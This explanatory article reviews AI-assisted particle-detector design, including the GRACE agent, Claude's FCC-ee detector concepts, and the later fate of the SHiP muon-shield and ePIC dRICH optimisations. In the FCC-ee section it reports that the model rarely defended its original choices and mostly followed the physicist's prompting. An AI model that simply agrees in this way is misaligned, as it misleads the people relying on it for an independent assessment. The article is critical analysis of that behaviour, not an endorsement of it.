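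The language model may have learned about these upgrades in training, an objection Hill and Ryoo partly answer. They instruct GRACE, under a "fair-date" rule, to use only knowledge available when the paper it is reading came out. The physics reference it consults contains textbook facts and no optimised designs, and every performance figure has to come from GRACE's own work.

These precautions don't rule out that the model recalled the upgrade, because an instruction can't remove what a model has learned in training. A plan for DarkSide-20k also came out in 2018, the same year as the DarkSide-50 paper, so even a perfect cut-off might not have hidden the plan. Simulating a proposal can show whether it works but not where the idea came from. A better test would use an invented detector for which the usual upgrade is the wrong choice, or a model trained only on text from before the upgrade,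 but Hill and Ryoo report neither.

Recall doesn't explain the results very well either, because a model repeating the published plans would probably have suggested silicon sensors. A simpler explanation is that the people who wrote the instructions had already chosen the direction that later counted as agreement. For DarkSide-50, they told the agent to "optimize PMT coverage for better light collection", where PMT is the old type of sensor. Hill and Ryoo accept that the proposals follow well-understood principles and see the value of GRACE in systematic exploration. On this evidence, GRACE can set up and run detector studies by itself, but it has not been shown to find a good design that specialists would have missed.

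Later papers have described the work more generously. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), an October review, credits GRACE with optimising all four detectors autonomously, although nobody simulated the proposed changes to ProtoDUNE-SP. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the agent can identify directions consistent with known upgrade priorities.

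### A detector for FCC-ee

In April 2026, Charles Young, a physicist at the SLAC laboratory in California, asked the language model Claude to propose detectors for FCC-ee, the electron–positron version of CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider. FCC-ee would collide particles at energies from 91 to 350 GeV and produce about a trillion Z bosons at the lowest energy. With so much data, the detector's stability and calibration would often limit the measurements. Radiation damage, a major constraint at the LHC, would hardly matter.

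The model worked in an ordinary chat window, without web search or simulation software. As Young describes in *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee*, it first produced two concepts without guidance. They used different technologies for the main parts, so that two experiments could check each other's results. Young then questioned the model's choices part by part, focusing on the main concept, CL1a, which became CL2a.

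| Part | CL1a | CL2a | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner silicon layers | Two separate systems | One system of six layers | The division came from LHC detectors and has no purpose here |
| Main tracker | Drift chamber, a gas volume strung with wires | Unchanged | – |
| Outer silicon | Separate layers for position and time | One layer for both | Less material |
| Electromagnetic calorimeter | Liquid argon with lead or tungsten | Lead tungstate crystals | No cold vessel in front |
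| Magnet | 2 tesla, outside the hadron calorimeter | 1.5 to 3 tesla, inside it | Lower cost, and a field matched to the beam energy |
| Hadron calorimeter | Steel and scintillator tiles | Unchanged | – |
| Muon detectors | High-resolution gas detectors | Plastic scintillator bars | Simpler and precise enough |

The second concept, CL1b, had an all-silicon tracker, an electromagnetic calorimeter of silicon and tungsten, and a hadron calorimeter of fibres that measure scintillation and Cherenkov light separately. Comparing the two kinds of light corrects for differences between hadron showers. CL2b replaced the silicon tracker with a time projection chamber, in which charge drifts through gas to the ends and gives three-dimensional points along each particle's path. CL2b kept the two calorimeters and adopted CL2a's magnet, muon detectors and silicon layers.

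The change of electromagnetic calorimeter began when Young asked how thick the cold vessel was. Liquid argon needs an insulated container, whose inner wall amounts to 0.10 to 0.15 radiation lengths. The chance that a photon turns into an electron and a positron in x radiation lengths of material is approximately

1 − exp(−7x/9)

or 7.5% to 11% for this wall. These photons reach the calorimeter as spread-out pairs and are harder to measure. In front of the crystals there would be only about 0.005 radiation lengths of support, so fewer than one photon in 200 would convert there.

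Young calls this argument decisive, but the crystals would have had better energy resolution even without the wall. Their stochastic term is about 3%, compared with the model's estimate of 7% to 10% for liquid argon. The model had passed over crystals because radiation damages them at the LHC, which is not a concern at FCC-ee. But the crystals divide a shower into only two segments along its depth, while a silicon and tungsten calorimeter has about 30 layers. The extra layers help to separate overlapping particles in a jet.

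The magnet was moved mainly to save money. A coil's cost rises roughly with the cube of its radius, so a 4-metre coil costs about (4/2.5)³ ≈ 4 times as much as a 2.5-metre one. The smaller coil puts about 0.4 interaction lengths of metal in front of the hadron calorimeter. (An interaction length is the average distance a hadron travels before it hits a nucleus.) About a third of hadrons would interact in the coil, since 1 − exp(−0.4) = 0.33. Young accepts this because the tracker measures the charged hadrons, and neutral ones carry only about a tenth of a jet's energy.

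### Errors in the first concepts

Some of the model's mistakes were errors of logic. A small calorimeter near the beam measures the collision rate by counting electrons and positrons that scatter at small angles. Its inner edge is 150 millimetres from the beam, and the relative error in the rate is about twice the relative error in that distance. To measure the rate to one part in 10,000, physicists have to know the distance to 7.5 thousandths of a millimetre. The model proposed monitoring the edge's position with the same scattered particles, but then a drop in the count could mean either that there were fewer collisions or that the edge had moved. The revised concept uses separate position sensors.

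The model's estimate for the drift chamber was also too optimistic. A particle crossing 2 metres of the gas frees electrons in about 2,400 places. Counting them all would measure the particle's rate of ionisation, which helps to identify it, to 1/√2,400, or 2%. Young pointed out that some of the freed electrons ionise more gas and produce extra signals that look the same. Signals from both sides of a wire also overlap in time, which doubles the rate that the electronics must handle. The model had missed this doubling, and Young had to press the point. The real precision would probably be worse than 2%, though perhaps still better than the usual method's 5% to 6%.

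The model chose muon detectors that were more precise than necessary. They could locate a muon to within a tenth of a millimetre, but a centimetre is enough once the muon has scattered through the calorimeters and the coil. Young thinks the model favoured technologies that appear often in recent papers. The first concepts fit that explanation, and recall of published work is easier to see in them than in the GRACE tests.

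Young credits the model with quick estimates and useful surveys of the options, but most of the important changes began with a question from Young. Parts that Young did not question went largely unexamined. The model rarely defended its original choices, so its agreement with the revisions is not an independent second opinion, and a physicist with different preferences might have ended up with a different detector.

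### Comparison with the established concepts

The AI's designs combine known parts in new ways. Most of its choices already appear in the four detector concepts that physicists have formally submitted for FCC-ee. CL1a combines the drift chamber of the IDEA concept with calorimeters like those of ALLEGRO. CL1b combines the tracker and electromagnetic calorimeter of CLD with IDEA's fibre calorimeter, and CL2b combines those of ILD-FCCee with the same fibre calorimeter. None of the four concepts, as Young describes them, has the lead tungstate crystals of CL2a, but CMS has used such crystals for years.

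There is no fair comparison of performance because Young did not simulate any of the AI's concepts. Their performance figures come from scaling arguments, short calculations and published results for other detectors. For example, CL2a has an estimated jet energy error of 3.5% to 4.5% at 45 GeV. Published simulations of the ILD concept give about 3% to 4%, but ILD has a stronger magnet and a more finely divided calorimeter, so those results can't be applied directly to CL2a.

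Some assumptions are also optimistic. The beam pipe in the final layout is 0.08% of a radiation length thick, while Young reports elsewhere that current plans point to about 0.6%. Scattering grows roughly with the square root of thickness, so particles would scatter about 2.7 times as much in the thicker pipe before reaching the first sensor. Young writes that the concepts "are not proposed as final designs" and that readers should not compare them at face value with the established ones.

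Full simulation could settle some of the disputed choices. CL2a does not measure Cherenkov light separately in its crystals, because the extra filtered sensor would reduce the detected scintillation light by about a third and increase the energy error from that light by about 20%. The crystal calorimeter that Chung and Wu gave their AI agents measures both kinds of light and has almost the same target resolution. The agents tested its geometry in full simulation. Chung and Wu see the work as a step towards the first detector designed entirely by AI.

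## From a better score in simulation to a detector that can be built

Nearly every gain described so far exists only in simulation. A program's design is worth building only if it beats the baseline design in a fair comparison and the simulated detector resembles one that engineers can build and run for years. The SHiP muon shield and the dRICH are the best test cases, because the experiments they belong to had settled much of their design by late 2026.

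### Conditions for a fair comparison

The two designs should cost the same and fit in the same space. Otherwise the comparison mostly measures the difference in budget, since a thicker crystal or a longer shield will usually score better. A specialist given the same extra metre might have used it just as well. This objection doesn't apply if the program's design is both better and cheaper.

The baseline also needs as much tuning as its rival, unlike TomOpt's, which the program's developers drew up quickly. A simple remedy is to run the specialists' layout through the same search program, with the same number of simulations. *SHiP experiment challenges* (Ferro-Luzzi, 2026) describes a similar comparison, in which a group at the University of Zurich tuned three layouts for the muon shield in the same software. All three cut the rate in the first tracking station to about 50,000 muons a second,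 which was good enough for the experiment. If the group had tuned only one layout, it would probably have looked clearly better than the other two.

The final test should use simulations that were not used in the search. Suppose a program tries 100 equally good designs, each with a true score of 80, and each simulation has a random error of 2. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 85, which will look like a 5-point improvement. In a new simulation, the winning design will score about 80. The Zurich group searched with a few million simulated muons and then checked the results with 500 million.

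Even that check can't reveal a mistake in the simulation that produced the muons. To test that simulation, SHiP physicists measured the muons from a target at CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron and compared them with the prediction. Ferro-Luzzi calls the agreement remarkable.

### When the reconstruction favours one design

Reconstruction software made for one detector can rank two designs wrongly. In an invented example, hadrons of 100 GeV enter a calorimeter with a front and a back section. Half of them shower early and leave 70 GeV in the front and 30 in the back. The other half shower late and leave 30 in the front and 70 in the back. In design A, the sensors record 10% of the energy in both sections. The reconstruction adds the two signals and multiplies by 10, which gives 100 GeV for both groups. Random fluctuations add an error of 8 GeV.

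Design B has a random error of only 6 GeV, but its back section records just 5% of the energy deposited there. An early shower gives signals of 7 and 1.5, and a late one gives 3 and 3.5. A's reconstruction turns these into 85 and 65 GeV. Rescaling the results to average 100 GeV still leaves early showers at about 113 GeV and late ones at about 87. Together with the random error, this gives a typical error of √(13.3² + 6²) = 14.6 GeV. A reconstruction made for B would multiply the front signal by 10 and the back signal by 20, which would give 100 GeV for both kinds of shower and leave only the random error.

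| | Error of design A | Error of design B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction made for A | 8% | 14.6% |
| Reconstruction made for each design | 8% | 6% |

B is the better calorimeter, but with A's software it looks nearly twice as bad as A. A search that kept this software fixed would reject B and everything similar to it. The bias can also favor the new designs if people develop new software during a search and then apply it unchanged to the old detector.

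Some reconstruction methods adjust automatically when the detector's geometry changes. In the dRICH search, Cisbani and colleagues traced each detected photon back from the sensor to the mirror and on to the particle's path. This calculation includes the mirror's position, so the same method works for both the old mirror and the new one. A neural network trained on one geometry doesn't adjust to a new one in this way.

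### What the score leaves out

Simulations used in a search are often simpler than the ones people trust for a final check. The SHiP collaboration's 2023 proposal to CERN explains that a full calculation of the magnetic field took too long to repeat for every candidate shield, so the search gave each block of iron a uniform field. In November 2024, *Status Report from the Search for Hidden Particles (SHiP) experiment* (Patel, 2024) reported that the searches still used uniform fields, and that preliminary tests with a more realistic field suggested a significant rise in muon hits. By the time of the three-way comparison, the Zurich software calculated a field map for each design during the search.

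Engineering a single magnet adds requirements such as limiting radiation damage and tolerating coil failures. In *Conceptual Electromagnetic Design of a Magnetised Hadron Stopper for the BDF/SHiP Experiment*, Ferrentino, Liebsch and colleagues describe the first magnet of the shield, directly behind the target. Patel puts the radiation there at about 200,000 grays a year; five grays can kill a person. Ferrentino and colleagues placed the coil 1.7 metres from the beam to limit the damage. The coil has 240 turns and needs water cooling. If half of the turns fail, the other half can carry twice the current and keep the field at 1.9 tesla.

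If the whole coil fails, engineers have to lift off the top of the magnet while the iron is still magnetised. Sheets of non-magnetic material, 6 millimetres thick, weaken the attraction enough for hydraulic cylinders to do this. But whenever the magnet is running, the coil has to drive the field through those sheets. At 1.2 tesla, crossing a total of 12 millimetres takes about 11,500 ampere-turns (the current multiplied by the number of turns), roughly a quarter of what the coil supplies. A two-dimensional model had also underestimated the total requirement at 38,000 ampere-turns. The three-dimensional model gives 44,000, because the space for the coil squeezes the field in the iron around it. The first SHiP search could not take any of this into account, because its objective included only the weight and the muons.

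Manufacturing can also fix a parameter that a program could otherwise tune. One search for SHiP's tracker adjusted the tilt angle of some of its straws. In the design that Ferro-Luzzi presents, the straws come in modules 4 metres long and 32 centimetres high, and raising one end of a module by the module's height tilts it by 4.6 degrees. An angle of 6 degrees might give slightly better measurements, but the modules would no longer stack neatly.

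Sometimes people accept a worse score to get a detector that is easier to build. The SHiP collaboration has replaced the steel vacuum vessel in which its particles were to decay, which weighed about 300 tonnes, with a balloon of helium that weighs about 300 kilograms. Neutrinos hit helium more often than the thin air left in a vacuum, so the background rises, and a search that counted only background would have kept the steel vessel. For decays that the detector records completely, Patel estimates 0.35 background events with helium instead of 0.07 with the vacuum. For those it records in part, the estimates are 0.72 and 0.01.

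Improving the score of one part may not be what the whole experiment needs most. Two muons that cross SHiP by chance can look like the decay of a new particle. Ferro-Luzzi estimates that about 140,000 such pairs, give or take 110,000, would remain in each one-second burst of beam after checks on the shape of the tracks. By the same estimate, precise timing would reduce them to about 700 in 15 years, and detectors around the decay volume would have to remove the rest. The number of chance pairs grows with the square of the muon rate, so a shield that halved the rate would leave a quarter of them. But better timing or better veto detectors could achieve the same reduction, perhaps for less money.

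Detectors also have to serve measurements that nobody included in the objective. *The detector system of the SHiP/NA67 experiment at CERN* (Climescu, 2026) reports that the collaboration is adjusting the field of SHiP's spectrometer magnet for many kinds of hypothetical particle, since a field tuned for one could be poor for the others. The problem is larger for a general-purpose detector like ePIC, where the dRICH helps identify electrons as well as pions and kaons.

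### What became of the SHiP shield

The shield that Bayesian optimisation produced between 2017 and 2021 will not be built in that form, although one paper described a version of it as approved for construction. It had six magnets of grain-oriented steel, which is rolled to make it easier to magnetise in one direction, with an assumed field of 1.7 tesla. The collaboration later developed an alternative with more attention to engineering. It had ordinary iron, a more cautious field of 1.6 tesla, and what the collaboration calls a *tuned return yoke*. The yoke is the iron that carries the field back around the outside of a magnet. Replacing some of this iron with non-magnetic material spreads out the return field, which would otherwise bend some muons back towards the detector.

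The move to a smaller hall then led to another round of machine optimisation. *Post-LS3 Experimental Options in ECN3* (2023) explains that a shorter shield would let the experiment sit closer to the target, where a smaller and cheaper detector could catch as many of the particles it was designed to find. A Bayesian search tuned the hybrid layout, which has a single superconducting magnet at the front. Several of the resulting designs let through about 20,000 muons a second, no more than the older six-magnet shield, and were about 10 metres shorter. The collaboration chose one that also kept muons away from the neutrino detector, although this had not been a goal of the search.

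That design did not survive either. At the end of 2025, the collaboration chose the tuned return yoke from the three layouts that the Zurich group had optimised. The muon rate can't have decided the matter, since all three were good enough. Ferro-Luzzi lists several obstacles to the hybrid:

- The forces on the superconducting coils are the main technical problem.
- The magnet would add something like 10 million Swiss francs to the cost.
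- It would have to be ready for beam in 2031.

According to Patel, the magnet would also need about 125 kilometres of superconducting tape, and the research programme had received 4.7 kilometres. The third layout used as little iron as possible and only ordinary coils. The tuned yoke was probably chosen over this layout because physicists can replace some of the yoke's slabs with detectors. Climescu notes that the modular construction allows this, and the neutrino detector now sits inside the shield.

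By September 2026, the layout was "essentially frozen". Ferro-Luzzi expects five or six magnets of 200 to 300 tons each, for a total of 1,000 to 1,800 tons. The hand-designed shield of 2017 weighed about 1,900 short tons, so the final design may retain only a little of the first search's weight savings. The comparison is rough because the hall and the neutrino detector have changed.

The program's designs were dropped and people invented the layout that was adopted, but they kept the method and used a program to tune it. The Zurich group also needed a faster simulation for this work, since even simplified studies had taken weeks on large computer clusters. In *Ultra-Fast Muon Transport via Histogram Sampling on GPUs*, Cattelan, Qasim and colleagues (2025) used Geant4 to record how much momentum muons lose, and how far they scatter, in 2 centimetres of a material. They did this for 95 momentum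 ranges, with 5 million muons in each. A graphics processor then moves a simulated muon forward 2 centimetres at a time, draws its momentum loss and scattering at random from the recorded values, and calculates how the magnetic field bends its path.

The results agreed well with Geant4 for 50 GeV muons in 10 metres of iron. Because these tables describe only the material, they stay valid for any shape of iron, whereas a learned surrogate can fail on a shield unlike those in its training data. The tables leave out the decay of muons in flight.

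*SHiP's Muon Shield Optimization with Machine Learning* (Cattelan, Frisella and colleagues, August 2026) describes a chain in which learned models also generate the incoming muons and calculate the magnetic field. The paper reports that this shortens the simulations from months to hours, and calls the result the first complete optimisation of the shield with the full number of muons and all realistic constraints. That would remove the main weakness of the earlier searches. But earlier simplifications got the field wrong, so it is still worth taking the time to calculate the final magnets' field by conventional methods.

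### What became of the dRICH search

The 2019 search for the dRICH recommended thicker aerogel with a higher refractive index. Five years later, *Particle Identification with the ePIC detector at the EIC* (2024) still gave a refractive index of 1.02 and a thickness of 4 centimetres as the baseline for ePIC. The design has since moved halfway towards the search's recommendation. *Simulation Study for Particle Identification with the dRICH of the ePIC Experiment* (Boasso, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a new default index of 1.026, which is within the range the search found to be about equally good.

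| | Baseline in 2019 | Search, with range of no clear loss | ePIC in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerogel refractive index | 1.02 | 1.030 (1.025 to 1.030) | 1.026 |
| Aerogel thickness | 4 cm | 6.0 cm (4.6 to 6.0 cm) | 4 cm |

Boasso and colleagues compared two real types of aerogel and don't cite the earlier search, so the match does not show that ePIC acted on the search's result. The new type gives more light, since the light from a fast particle grows with 1 − 1/n², where n is the refractive index, and this is about 35% higher at 1.026 than at 1.019. It also scatters less of that light, which sharpens the measured angles. The search had tuned the index and thickness of one kind of aerogel, so it could not choose a clearer one. Cisbani and colleagues had concluded that a higher index would help only with thicker aerogel, but the benefit seems to depend less on thickness when the aerogel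 is clearer.

The objective in 2019 had no penalty for thickness, and the program chose the thickest aerogel allowed. Boasso and colleagues simulated a thickness of 6 centimetres and found a clear improvement, with no sign that the extra aerogel absorbed its own light. With 50% more light, the separation of pions and kaons would improve by up to about 22%, if physicists could measure every extra photon equally well. But thicker aerogel would complicate construction, and the collaboration has no plans to use it.

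The sensors have also changed. The 2019 simulation assumed photomultiplier tubes and a modest amount of random noise. ePIC will use silicon sensors, which work in a magnetic field but become noisier as radiation damages them. Boasso and colleagues expect up to 300,000 false signals a second in each channel after five years at the collider's highest intensity. The aerogel can separate pions from kaons by three standard deviations only up to a certain momentum, and in simulation this noise lowers that limit by about 1.5 GeV/c. The 2019 search had raised it by only 1 GeV/c. An effect left out of the simulation can therefore outweigh the search's entire gain in the aerogel, although the current design still meets its requirements with the noise included.

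The search's larger gain was in the gas, where it raised the limit from 58 to 64 GeV/c. This gain was also less useful than one would expect from its score, because the detector only has to work up to about 50 GeV/c. The extra range is a safety margin, some of which may be needed for the noise and crowding of real collisions. The aerogel mattered more, because the gas starts to identify kaons at about 12 GeV/c and the aerogel has to work well beyond that point for the two ranges to overlap. The harmonic mean in the objective treated both materials equally and included neither of these requirements.

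It is unclear whether ePIC has adopted any of the mirror and sensor positions from the later AID2E search. Diefenthaler and colleagues write only that the dRICH working group saw the first results.

### Who designs the detector?

Press accounts of the *Nature* review say that laboratories have built some of the AI designs, but none of the particle detectors described here has reached that stage. SHiP's detectors are still prototypes and its shield has not been built, ePIC's aerogel is thinner than in the program's design, and the GENETIS team has published no measurements of a finished antenna. The built designs seem to come from fields such as quantum optics, where an experiment can fit on a table. A group there can try an unusual arrangement of mirrors and take it apart if it fails, which is not possible with a thousand tons of iron.

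People who build detectors have good reason to be skeptical. In both cases above, the program found a real improvement in its simulation, but the experiment then changed the hall, the sensors or the material. Cisbani and colleagues say that deciding how large a loss of score is acceptable requires knowledge of the field. Diefenthaler and colleagues describe AI as complementing specialists' expertise.

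Tommaso Dorigo, a founder of the MODE collaboration, has argued for giving programs more freedom. In 2022, Dorigo and colleagues questioned whether traditional detector layouts are still the best. Dorigo's answer to part of the builders' objection is that costs and other practical limits can go into the objective, as long as people write them down. The SHiP searches support this, since they improved once the Zurich group included realistic fields, but it took years to discover which limits mattered.

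The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Dorigo describes the aim as helping people to design experiments, and no builder quoted here wants to go back to scanning parameters by hand. The open question is how much of the layout people should let a program change. At SHiP, people came up with every large layout change, from the superconducting magnet to the tuned yoke.

People also supplied the parts and the goal for Mario Krenn's first success in Vienna, then checked the program's answer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that software has designed experiments that improve on human designs, but that humans are still "doing a lot of baby-sitting".

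A design that works but that no one can yet explain is a greater risk for a detector than for a tabletop experiment, where a quick test can replace the explanation. In a simulated detector, an unexplained gain may be an error. The array of water tanks grew into a triangle partly because of where the program placed its simulated showers, which physicists discovered by asking why the shape had appeared. By contrast, Climescu can explain what each part of SHiP's adopted shield does: the front magnets bend the fastest muons aside, the iron absorbs the slowest, the diluted field deals with those in between, and magnets of opposite polarity at the end remove most of the rest.
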